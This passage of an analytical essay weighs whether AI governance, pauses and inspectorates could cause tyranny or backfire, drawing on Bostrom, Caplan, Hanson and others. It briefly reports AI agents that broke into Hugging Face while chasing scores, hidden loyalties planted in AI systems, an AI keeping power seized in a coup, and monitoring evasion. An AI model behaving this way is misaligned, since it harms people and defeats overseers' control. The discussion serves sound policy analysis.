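A surveillance system is dangerous even if its builders intend to leave it switched off, because a later government would only have to switch it on. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism." He also warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. If people with a harmful ideology captured it, they might never permit the experiments that could show a better way to live.

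His argument for stronger governance doesn't by itself require that governance to be legitimate. He notes that a single superpower dominant enough to impose safety on everyone else in an emergency would, in theory, be sufficient. So someone who cares only about preventing devastation could be satisfied with the kind of governance the objectors fear.

Tabarrok goes further, arguing that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk overall. Even if it stayed loyal to its purpose, it would first have to stay in power, so it would crush dissent and look for scapegoats. Some of the deadliest events in history have been states killing or starving their own people. It would also hold back harmless technologies, because new industries create new rivals. European landowners, for example, lost much of their power when merchants and industrialists grew rich.

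Such a state would also want dangerous technology for itself. Bostrom suggests that a global institution might keep some nuclear weapons in case a state tried to rebuild its own, and his Panopticon relies on AI that watches everybody and alerts officers who can send the police. Tabarrok finds it absurd to reduce the risk from AI by building such a system. Finally, a government that can solve a problem may not do so. Most states could tax carbon or abolish wasteful farm subsidies, but they don't, because well-organised groups benefit from the present rules. A world state would have even more money to hand out, and its voters would know even less about its decisions.

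This argument is strong against a permanent world police state, but much weaker against an inspectorate that counts chips, has no army and leaves its members' laws alone. Tabarrok concedes that moderate international policing of the most dangerous technologies could reduce risk without the same danger of overreach, as it has with nuclear weapons. But he doubts that governments would improve AI governance in practice. He also assumes that the state must suppress danger for centuries. A regime that needed to last only twenty years would have less reason to crush potential challengers, if its leaders really meant to give up power.

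In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson worries that people who reason from unlikely disasters will choose bad policies, and he cites the legal saying that bad cases make bad law. For every extreme scenario that favours more governance, there may be another that favours less, and nobody has a good way to weigh them. Hanson had also seen no data showing that small groups were becoming more destructive. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon score about the same per dollar on an index of lethality.

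That comparison is of little use for judging companies building superintelligence, which aren't small actors and wouldn't be using guns. The point about extreme scenarios is better, because a writer who takes a 5% chance of extinction seriously can't dismiss a 5% chance of endless tyranny as science fiction.

Hanson also argues in *World Government Risks Collective Suicide* that competition protects civilisation from its own mistakes. If one of many powers destroys itself through bad policy, others can take over its land and resources, but nobody would be left to do so if there were only one power. The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* that people often escape a bad government by moving to another country, but nobody could leave a world government.

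The more AI governance makes countries alike, the more these arguments apply to it. An agreement that covered only large training runs would still let countries differ on taxes, religion and schools, and people could still emigrate. But if the limit on AI turned out to be a mistake, no country would be free to ignore it and show the others that they would be better off without it.

### Fear as a route to world government

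The investor Peter Thiel has made a religious version of this objection. In lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, he suggested that the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy, could come to power by constantly warning of catastrophe and promising peace and safety. In their essay *Voyages to the End of the World* (2025), he and Sam Wolfe identify a similar figure in the comic *Watchmen*, whose villain stages an attack to frighten the superpowers into peace.

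The political argument can be made without the theology. People who would never want a world government for its own sake might accept one if they were frightened enough, and frightened people are unlikely to insist on good safeguards. The economist Bryan Caplan had already made much the same argument in secular terms. His chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", in a passage he quotes on Econlib (2008), warns that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the justification for a world government, which could then turn totalitarian. The theology adds a prediction that a totalitarian world ruler, the Antichrist, will come, but that prediction is not evidence for anyone who doesn't share Thiel's faith.

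The Cold War is some evidence against this argument. As Bostrom notes, both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could begin at any time, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Governments were very frightened and still refused to give up much control. Fear may make it easier for a government to expand its powers at home, where it doesn't need its rivals' agreement, so domestic emergency powers are probably a more realistic danger than a sudden world state.

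### Building early and dividing control

Bostrom replies that refusing to build anything now might also lead to tyranny. He expects that if terrorists destroyed several cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. States that design a system calmly, with safeguards, could avoid building a worse one in a panic.

Whether building governance early reduces the risk of tyranny depends on how likely a crisis is to make people build it in a panic. Suppose a system built early and calmly carries a 5% risk of permanent tyranny, while one built in a panic carries a 20% risk. If there is a 40% chance of such a crisis, doing nothing carries an 8% risk, and building early lowers the risk by three percentage points. If the chance is only 10%, doing nothing carries a 2% risk, and building early raises it by three percentage points. The two risks are equal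 when the chance of a crisis is 25%.

The calculation also assumes that a system built calmly would replace one built in a panic. A frightened government might instead take over the existing inspectorate and remove its safeguards, which would be quicker than building a new one.

One way to make that harder is to ensure no one can operate the system alone. Bostrom describes "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must give permission before anyone can use the system, and each decision-maker sees only the information they need. For AI, inspectors might learn how much computation a data centre had used without seeing what the company was working on. The United States, China and a group of smaller countries might each hold one of the keys needed to order a closer search.

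Suppose each of three parties has a 10% chance of falling into the wrong hands, and each party that doesn't has a 10% chance of refusing a justified request. If these chances are independent, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule for using the system | Chance that captured parties can use it | Chance that honest parties block a justified request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One party decides alone | 10% | 10% |
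| Any two of three must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring all three parties to agree almost removes the risk of capture, but it blocks more than a quarter of justified requests, which could be fatal in an emergency. Requiring two of the three to agree reduces both the risk of capture and the risk of blocking a justified request, compared with letting one party decide.

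The real benefit would be smaller, because the chances aren't independent. If a single war or financial crisis has a 5% chance of bringing all three parties under the same control, the risk of capture can't fall below 5% under any of these rules. Dividing control among three agencies of one government therefore reduces the risk much less than dividing it among rivals who distrust each other. Bostrom says further study is needed on how likely such a system is to work in practice.

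### Why past totalitarian regimes ended

Even a captured regime might not last. Caplan asked whether totalitarian states had fallen for reasons that would always apply or whether the world had been lucky. His extracts from a draft chapter, published on Econlib (2005), cover the main cases. After Stalin died, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people, and its Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Nazi Germany was defeated in war after less than thirteen years of Hitler's rule.

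Two of these three regimes softened after a dictator died and successors with different views took over. To last, a totalitarian state must therefore produce leaders who remain loyal to its beliefs. Caplan thinks this is difficult as long as freer countries exist. A state that keeps its future leaders ignorant of the outside world falls dangerously behind its rivals, but if it lets them learn, they lose faith when they discover that people elsewhere live better.

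He concludes that the main technological danger is any technology that solves the problem of succession, and the main political danger is movement towards world government. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind and no freer neighbours for its people to envy. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists technologies that could help a totalitarian regime, including better surveillance, ways to engineer people's behaviour and treatments that let dictators live much longer. Such treatments might come from the same medical progress that makes people reluctant to delay AI.

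Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more, though he admits that this involves guesswork. Because the estimate is all-things-considered, we can't use it to work out how much any particular mechanism would add to the risk. If the baseline were 5%, governance in the earlier example would stop being good in expectation once it raised the probability above 8.75%.

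He was also much less worried about the alternative. His chapter appeared in a book that covered AI among other dangers, and after reading the whole book, he wrote on Econlib that only nuclear war gave him pause. He argues that inaction is underrated, since many countries that did nothing about poverty gradually grew rich, while countries that waged total war on it often starved. This is good advice for problems that leave time to correct mistakes, but someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone can agree with him about poverty and still reject his comparison.

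### How AI could make a regime permanent

Advanced AI might solve the succession problem completely. The writer Holden Karnofsky had argued that this could be the most important century in history, but he admitted in *Weak point in “most important century”* that his case for lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and drew on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel later wrote a much fuller version with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman, *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022).

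Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that a regime could use AI to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Digital information doesn't have to decay, so the regime could store an extremely detailed description of its goals, or perhaps a simulation of its founder's mind, and have AI systems consult it whenever a question arose. It could keep copies in different places, compare them regularly and correct any that had changed. AI systems could also run the economy, the police and the army, so the regime wouldn't depend on people who might lose faith or refuse orders. If it already controlled the whole world, only a natural disaster too large to survive or a powerful alien civilisation could remove it.

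They argue that lock-in would be feasible, not that it is likely. The regime they describe needs AI that can do practically any human job and that reliably pursues the goals its owners give it. Nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals it is given, which is the central problem in AI safety.

A treaty that stopped the development of such AI would also deny it to the treaty's enforcers. A dictator who took control of the inspectorate could use today's AI for surveillance, but would still need human generals and have to choose an heir. The regime might last longer than Stalin's without lasting forever. The risk of a permanent dictatorship is greater if governance reserves advanced AI for a few licensed companies or a single government project, because whoever took control of that project would have everything Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. A dictator could also break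 the ban in secret, so rivals would need the right to inspect the enforcers' computing centres.

Hanson doubts that a world government of any familiar kind would last long, because present forms of government become less competent and less accountable as they grow. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries more about a competent one with bad goals. He has long promoted futarchy, a system in which people choose goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. He fears that a world futarchy with the goal of lasting as long as possible and keeping its residents content might be very good at stopping rivals while humanity shrank towards extinction. The qualities that would make an institution good at preventing catastrophe would also make it hard to replace.

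### Tyranny without governance

AI could produce a tyranny even if nobody governs it. The objection usually overlooks this and compares a possible tyranny under governance with freedom without it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seized power in the past always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers who could refuse to shoot and officials who could refuse to obey. A leader with AI systems that could do these jobs would no longer need their cooperation.

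They describe three dangers. The head of a state or company could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into AI systems that others then use in the army or the civil service. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that was exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

These dangers can arise without a world government or a surveillance treaty, and guarding against them takes governance, such as rules that AI systems must refuse to help with a coup, independent audits for hidden loyalties, and arrangements that give several institutions access to the most powerful systems. An inspectorate could help even if no superintelligence ever escaped control, because a group secretly training its own AI army would need computing centres, which inspectors might find.

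A coup could also make an AI takeover more likely. One commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with that power, and couldn't easily ask other humans to keep the AI under control. An AI system with goals of its own could then keep the power for itself. Preventing coups would therefore make both catastrophe and tyranny less likely.

But governance can also make a coup more likely. A national project that moved all the best AI into one organisation would give its leaders the sole access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. The case that governance protects against tyranny is fairly strong for audits and shared access, but weak for a state monopoly.

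### How much added tyranny is too much

In the earlier example, lowering the risk of catastrophe by four percentage points gained 4 units and lost 1. A 3.75% chance of a tyranny worth −80 would cancel the net gain of 3, so that was the limit.

A tyranny might be less bad than extinction. Billions of people would still be alive, most of them would probably rather live under a dictator than die, and a regime that looks permanent could still fall. These reasons matter most to someone who counts only people alive today, because those people would suffer under the regime for no longer than a lifetime. Someone who cares about the long-term future may think tyranny and extinction are equally bad, because both destroy nearly everything humanity could have achieved. A regime that created enormous numbers of suffering minds could be worse than extinction.

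The result also depends on how governance affects coups. If governance adds three points of tyranny risk because it could be captured, but removes two by making coups harder, the total risk of tyranny rises by only one point. The table gives the largest risk of capture that governance can add and still break even.

| Value of tyranny (extinction is −100) | Governance lowers coup risk by 2 points | No effect on coups | Governance raises coup risk by 2 points |
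| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −50 | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| −80 | 5.75% | 3.75% | 1.75% |
| −100 | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| −150 | 4% | 2% | 0% |

Treating tyranny as being as bad as extinction lowers the limit only from 3.75% to 3%. The limit depends more on how governance affects coups. For someone who values tyranny at −100, it is five times as high if governance makes coups somewhat harder as it is if governance makes them somewhat easier. Finding out who would have access to advanced AI under a given proposal is therefore more useful here than arguing about whether a world dictatorship would be worse than death.

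The invented probabilities at the start of this section give an added 3% risk of tyranny. Even someone who thinks tyranny is 1.5 times as bad as extinction could accept that risk from an inspectorate that also makes coups harder. If cheap hardware doubled the chance that enforcement would grow into worldwide surveillance, the added risk would be 6%, and that person should reject the inspectorate, as should someone who thinks tyranny is only as bad as extinction. Someone who thinks tyranny is much less bad than extinction could still support it. The others could support it only if it prevented more coups or lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than four points.

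## How governance can fail or make catastrophe more likely

Governance backfires when it raises the probability of catastrophe (p1 > p0). In the earlier example, governance that cost 1 unit lowered the probability from 10% to 6%. If a treaty might instead backfire and raise the probability to 14%, it is good in expectation only if the chance of backfire is below 37.5%, assuming it adds no risk of tyranny.

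Bostrom lists 14 ways an AI pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. He also mentions some good that a failed campaign could do, such as persuading governments to fund safety research instead. The length of the list is not a measure of the danger, because he gives no probabilities and some of the items exclude each other. For example, a pause can't both collapse early and last forever.

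### Moving the work elsewhere

A rule that binds only some developers changes who builds dangerous AI. If careful companies stop, their engineers, investors and customers can move to companies in countries without the rule. A pause that halves dangerous research could still raise the risk if the remaining developers were three times as likely to lose control of what they built.

An international agreement can also push work into secret programmes. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Secrecy made the work more dangerous for people nearby. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, more than 60 people died, and officials blamed contaminated meat.

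Exemptions for national security create a similar problem inside a country. The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. If a pause had the same exemption, armed forces could hire the engineers and rent the data centres that the pause left idle. Bostrom expects this to lead to more work on destructive uses, less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety research.

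Restricted work doesn't always move elsewhere, however. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticises the common assumption that nobody can stop a useful technology. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention banned hostile weather modification, and research on it seems to have declined. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because states gave up little by banning a weapon that was never very effective.

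### What warnings do

Asking governments to control superintelligence requires telling them how powerful it might be, and some officials will conclude that their country must have it first. In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American programme that built one, although Germany never came close to building its own.

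Warnings about AI have probably already done much of the harm they could do by encouraging a race, since some leaders, including President Trump, already see superintelligence as a prize to be won. Further warnings may still intensify the race, but without them states are unlikely to agree to end it.

Warnings can also reduce public trust. In February 2019, OpenAI held back its full GPT-2 language model because it feared misuse, and in November it released the model without any obvious disaster. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post about Anthropic's latest slowdown, a developer complains of having "heard this song since 2019".

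One uneventful release should change people's minds very little. Suppose someone is undecided between experts who put the risk of a release at 10% and experts who put it at 0.1%. If nothing goes wrong, their confidence in the more worried experts should fall only from 50% to about 47%. But the public may well lose more confidence than that. Pausing too early does similar damage, because people who think the first pause was pointless will resist a second. This is a problem for campaigners, since nobody knows in advance which warning will matter.

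Bostrom also worries about how opponents would react. AI companies and officials could band together, play down the danger and cut off the safety researchers who work with them. If a few campaigners turned violent, politicians might find it harder to pass any sensible rule.

### Captured rules and paperwork

A regulator is captured when it serves the companies it is supposed to control. An AI agency could be captured without bribery, because it would need staff who understand the technology, and most of those people work for AI companies or hope to. It would also depend on the companies for test results.

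Regulators can be captured even in industries with high safety standards, such as aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work to certify the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators concluded that the agency had delegated too much. A captured agency can be worse than none, because people take fewer precautions when they believe somebody competent is checking.

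Paperwork can crowd out safety work. Regulators tend to ask for more reports because it is easier to check whether a company has filed a report than whether its model is safe. The few experts who would otherwise be testing the model then have to write them. In the 2010s, a full environmental review under the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 took about four and a half years on average and ran to more than 600 pages, including for projects meant to help the environment.

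### When a pause ends

A pause on training can make later progress more dangerous if chips and methods keep improving. Suppose these improvements let companies use four times as much effective computing power each year. Over five years, companies would normally take five fourfold steps, with a chance to study each model before building the next. If a rule froze only the size of training runs, the first company to resume could take all five steps at once, increasing effective computing power 1,024 times (4^5). Safety researchers would have had five extra years, but only old models to study.

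In Bostrom's most extreme version, the pause holds until people can build dangerous systems with ordinary consumer hardware, at which point no one could enforce it. Scher and colleagues try to avoid this by controlling chips as well as training. States could also lift a limit gradually, for instance by raising it fourfold every six months.

A pause might never end. Bostrom suggests that the people in charge could keep deciding "not today", either because the danger always feels close or because they are usually healthy enough to wait a few more decades. Meanwhile, the world would remain exposed to the misuse of existing AI and to other dangers that better AI might have reduced.

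### A company's pause, a government's and an international one

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause: a slowdown by the leading company alone, a government moratorium, and a prohibition agreed between states. The company's slowdown is less likely than the other two to cause many of the harms he lists.

InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next main model by six weeks, moved more than 100 specialists to security work and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company also won't use that model to make later ones more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require pauses of 60 to 90 days between model generations.

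Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original training date or can confirm the new one. The 14-day rule exempts safety work, and the company decides what counts. Anthropic also kept releasing products on schedule. These are fair criticisms of the pause as a public safeguard, though they don't show that Anthropic wasted the time. The same post also mentions a larger sacrifice, in which Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and, by Amodei's account, probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

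A company's lead limits how long it can wait. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A six-week wait would use up almost half of a 93-day lead.

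Other estimates of the gap are somewhat larger. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, estimated it at 4.4 months. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The earlier *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, so public tests may overstate open models' abilities. Even a ten-month lead would be too short to cover the 1.3-year pause that is often optimal in Bostrom's timing model.

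A government can maintain a pause for longer, but Bostrom thinks its involvement is more likely to lead to bureaucracy, military projects and coups. He expects a moratorium by technical officials to end more reliably than one that follows a mass campaign against AI, because the campaign might make the idea of superintelligence shameful. A rule that allowed development once a system met safety standards would be better in theory, but he doubts anyone can yet write the standards precisely enough.

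An international prohibition that also covered armed forces could avoid the shift to military work. But because AI development couldn't continue anywhere, the prohibition would be more likely to become permanent, and enforcing it could lead to the tyranny discussed earlier. If enforcement were loose, only the least cooperative states and secret programmes would carry on. Bostrom therefore sees some promise in short, limited agreements between the leading countries.

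NDTV reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that China's progress shows the United States shouldn't slow itself down with excessive regulation. This is a reasonable argument against a long American pause, but it also supports an agreement with China, since a lead of a few months gives the United States little time to act alone.

No treaty can recall a model that people have already downloaded, but inspectors could make the largest ones hard to run. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3, an earlier version, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Scher and colleagues would let anyone own 16 H100 chips without monitoring. Together those chips have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so the model would not fit on them without further compression. Smaller, better models may soon fit, though.

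### Rules based on training compute

Many proposals would regulate models based on the number of arithmetic operations needed to train them. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), citing an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A rule that started at 10^26 would miss these models, which include some of the most capable in the world.

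Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on this threshold meant the rules didn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. It expects this to affect its own models more than most rivals' models, because it thinks it trains more efficiently. This is some evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic only wants rules that hurt its rivals.

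The treaty's limit of 10^24 operations is a hundred times lower than 10^26, so it would probably still apply to these models. But it would also become less effective as methods improve. If the computing needed fell by two-thirds each year, as in the earlier example about chips, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would fit under the treaty's limit in a little over four years.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss instead. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and a lower loss means better predictions. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data OpenAI shared but points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning,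 which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

The figures below, which IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives from Kaplan's article, show how much this matters.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also have similar losses, though they came out almost three years apart. Kaplan warns that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a cap on pretraining could push them towards more reinforcement learning. The cap could then encourage the behaviour it was meant to prevent, because flawed reinforcement learning can teach models to chase scores,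 which is what the agents that broke into Hugging Face were doing.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, external auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next. These are harder to game than a single number, but they require far more access and judgement than counting chips, which makes it harder for one country to verify another's compliance.

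### The climb to Armageddon

Safety measures might do harm even when they work as intended. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2024), illustrate this with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her falling, so she will die instead of breaking a few bones. A friend who knew this should refuse to give it to her.

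The argument about AI has the same structure:

1. AI will certainly suffer a serious safety failure (in the paper, an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths).
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

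Safety measures that lower the chance of failure each year can still raise the expected damage, because they delay failure until AI is more powerful. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI becomes 50% more powerful each year, and the damage from its first failure grows in proportion, starting at 1 unit. If the chance of failure is 50% each year, the expected damage is 2 units. If safety measures lower that chance to 40%, failure comes later on average, and the expected damage doubles to 4 units.

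Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety could improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety, unlike destruction, requires great precision. AI could help with safety, but if its power to protect and its power to harm grew equally, chance fluctuations would eventually leave people unprotected when a threat arose.

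Other people would try to limit the damage when AI fails. The philosophers reply that no one can undo mass deaths, and that measures which limit damage may also delay failure until AI is more powerful. They accept that some measures are good at both making failure less likely and limiting the damage, just as handles fixed to the rock would make a climber less likely to fall and help her slow down if she did.

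The third reply is that we should consider more than the first failure. People might learn from it, or AI's benefits might outweigh it. Making the first failure as small as possible also isn't always the right goal. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. We should save it, even though the first successful attack would then be 15 times as deadly.

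Cappelen and colleagues respond that, with AI, we can't be sure the later disasters will happen anyway. The destruction of the village might prompt the town to protect itself. But then the early disaster helps only by leading people to adopt safety measures, and the argument was supposed to show that such measures do harm. If companies carried on after a disaster that killed 10,000 people, the early failure would not prevent the larger one.

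Robust governance is meant to make the first and third premises false. A limit on training makes failure less likely without letting AI become more powerful in the meantime, like keeping the climber at four feet until someone finds a rope. An off switch could reduce AI's power, like bringing her down. In the numerical example, safety measures that double the expected damage of a failure leave the total expected damage unchanged if they have a 50% chance of preventing failure altogether.

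"AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" argues that safety measures can make an eventual AI failure worse by letting systems become more powerful before they fail. According to the paper, this argument could support bans on some kinds of AI research or restrictions on hardware. It counts most against measures that make AI just safe enough to attract more money and speed up its development, such as a certificate that lets a company sell a model and immediately build a stronger one.

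### Response risk

Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for danger that comes from what people do about a hazard. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change counts it as part of risk, along with the hazard, the number of people exposed to it and how vulnerable they are. For example, governments could cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. If a war or volcanic eruption then stopped the spraying, the warming it had held back would arrive very quickly. A pause that freezes AI training but lets chips and methods improve has much the same weakness, because AI capabilities could jump when the pause ended.

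Cremer and Kemp worry most about the "stomp reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by taking emergency powers. The United States adopted the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance and detention, 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters, which found that more people died where leaders used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the size and severity of the disaster. The study doesn't show that the powers caused the deaths, since badly run governments may both declare more emergencies and handle them worse.

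Fear of a sudden attack led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons. This response to one existential danger made it easier for a reckless president to cause another kind of disaster by launching them. The fear also led to a great deal of secrecy, which Cremer and Kemp think did more to weaken democratic control than to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

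They don't conclude that governments should leave dangerous technology alone. They think researchers dismiss bans and moratoriums too quickly, partly because many assume technology can't be stopped. They want citizens' assemblies to examine proposals before governments adopt them, and expect ordinary people to be more careful than their leaders about catastrophic risks. Such assemblies could guard against panic and capture in a democracy, but would be less useful for a treaty with a state that doesn't let its citizens refuse.

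### Nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and nuclear power

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is part of the reason there aren't more, though American protection also made it easier for countries such as Germany and Japan to go without nuclear weapons. South Africa built six weapons and dismantled them. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

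Nuclear inspections are cheap, since the International Atomic Energy Agency has a regular budget of a few hundred million euros a year, but mistakes in enforcement can do great harm. Inspectors missed much of Iraq's secret nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. In 2003, the United States invaded Iraq partly over that programme, which no longer existed, even though inspectors had found no sign that it had restarted.

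Advanced AI resembles nuclear weapons in some ways that make it easier to govern. The best chips, like enriched uranium, come from very few places, and large training runs need buildings that are hard to hide. But a trained AI model, unlike a bomb, can be copied onto a hard disk. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded by keeping the number of nuclear states low, whereas even one uncontrolled superintelligence might cause a catastrophe.

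The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has the best record of any environmental treaty. It required countries to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and countries have eliminated about 99% of these chemicals. The US Environmental Protection Agency expects the treaty to prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Rich countries have paid several billion dollars to help poorer ones comply. Some of the replacement chemicals turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, but governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down.

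Some producers cheated even on the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. Scientists could detect this cheating by measuring the chemical in the air, but a secret training run leaves no such trace. Companies could also replace the chemicals at modest expense, whereas there is no cheap substitute for superintelligence that would satisfy a government hoping to dominate its rivals.

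Nuclear power is the most worrying precedent for people who want AI companies to be licensed. Strict rules probably prevented accidents, and no Western reactor has had one on the scale of Chernobyl. But American regulators approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012. High interest rates, slower growth in demand and cheap gas partly explain this, but regulation also made reactors slower and more expensive to build.

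Coal plants filled some of the gap. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had already prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution, so building fewer reactors probably meant more deaths. Economists estimated in 2019 that Germany's reactor closures were causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year. Regulators are blamed for nuclear accidents but not for deaths from coal smoke, and an AI agency would be similarly tempted to ignore patients harmed by its delays. The comparison is weaker for extinction, because even the worst reactor accident would leave most people alive to correct the rules.

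These cases are too few to give a reliable rate of backfire, and judging their results depends on what would have happened otherwise. But they count against the view that international control of dangerous technology always fails. The failures also differ, because the biological weapons treaty had no inspectors, though its drafters could have provided for them, while the problems with nuclear power rules came from the consequences regulators had reason to fear.

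### Faults that better design can fix

Drafters can fix some faults by writing better rules. They can cover military projects, control chips as well as training runs, test what models can do, and give a pause an end date. Capture, racing and lost public trust are harder to fix, because they come from the incentives of the people who write, apply and hear about the rules. These problems are therefore a better reason than the fixable faults to expect governance in general to disappoint.

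In the example at the start of this section, a 40% chance of backfire makes the treaty worth 3 − 8 × 0.4 = −0.2 units. If better drafting could halve that chance, the treaty would be worth +1.4 units, but if it could remove only one percentage point, the treaty would still be worth −0.12. It is therefore useful to ask critics whether they would support the same measure with its known faults removed.

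Fixing one fault in AI governance can make another worse. A treaty that covers armed forces is safer if states sign it, but they may be less likely to sign because armed forces are probably the part of government least willing to admit foreign inspectors. Setting an end date for a pause makes a permanent ban less likely, but companies may spend the pause buying chips to prepare for that date.

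## Whether the overall balance can be judged

So far, every conclusion drawn from the inequality has depended on invented numbers. To replace them, someone would have to estimate how governance would change the chances of catastrophe and tyranny, and how good or bad the following centuries would be. Some philosophers doubt that anyone has grounds for such estimates. If they are right, the question of whether governance is good in expectation may have no answer.

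### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

Philosophers call this problem cluelessness, and it seems to arise even for trivial acts. Someone who helps an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. Those children and their descendants will do far more good or harm than the help did. Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016) that these effects don't fade with time and probably won't cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects were each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of good, the total would be about 80 units from zero on average.

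These effects do cancel in expectation, however. Helping the old lady could lead to a dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that not helping her could. Greaves concludes that we can ignore such effects when we compare expected values.

In the harder cases, we have reasons to expect one option to have better long-term effects, different reasons to expect the other to, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to protect children from malaria. Saving children also changes the size of the population. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and others that it would be bad, but they aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they are equally strong. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between easy and hard cases fails, which would make the problem worse.

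Greaves says governments face hard cases whenever they make a large policy decision, such as whether to go to war. AI governance is clearly a hard case. States that learn to inspect each other's computing centres may handle later dangers better, but they may also get better at controlling their own citizens. A slower transition would give people more time to work out how to treat digital minds, but it could leave that decision to today's governments. These effects have no symmetry that would let us assume they cancel out.

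Greaves isn't sure how serious the problem is. Choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people make such choices without feeling paralysed.

### When estimates run from −2 to +5

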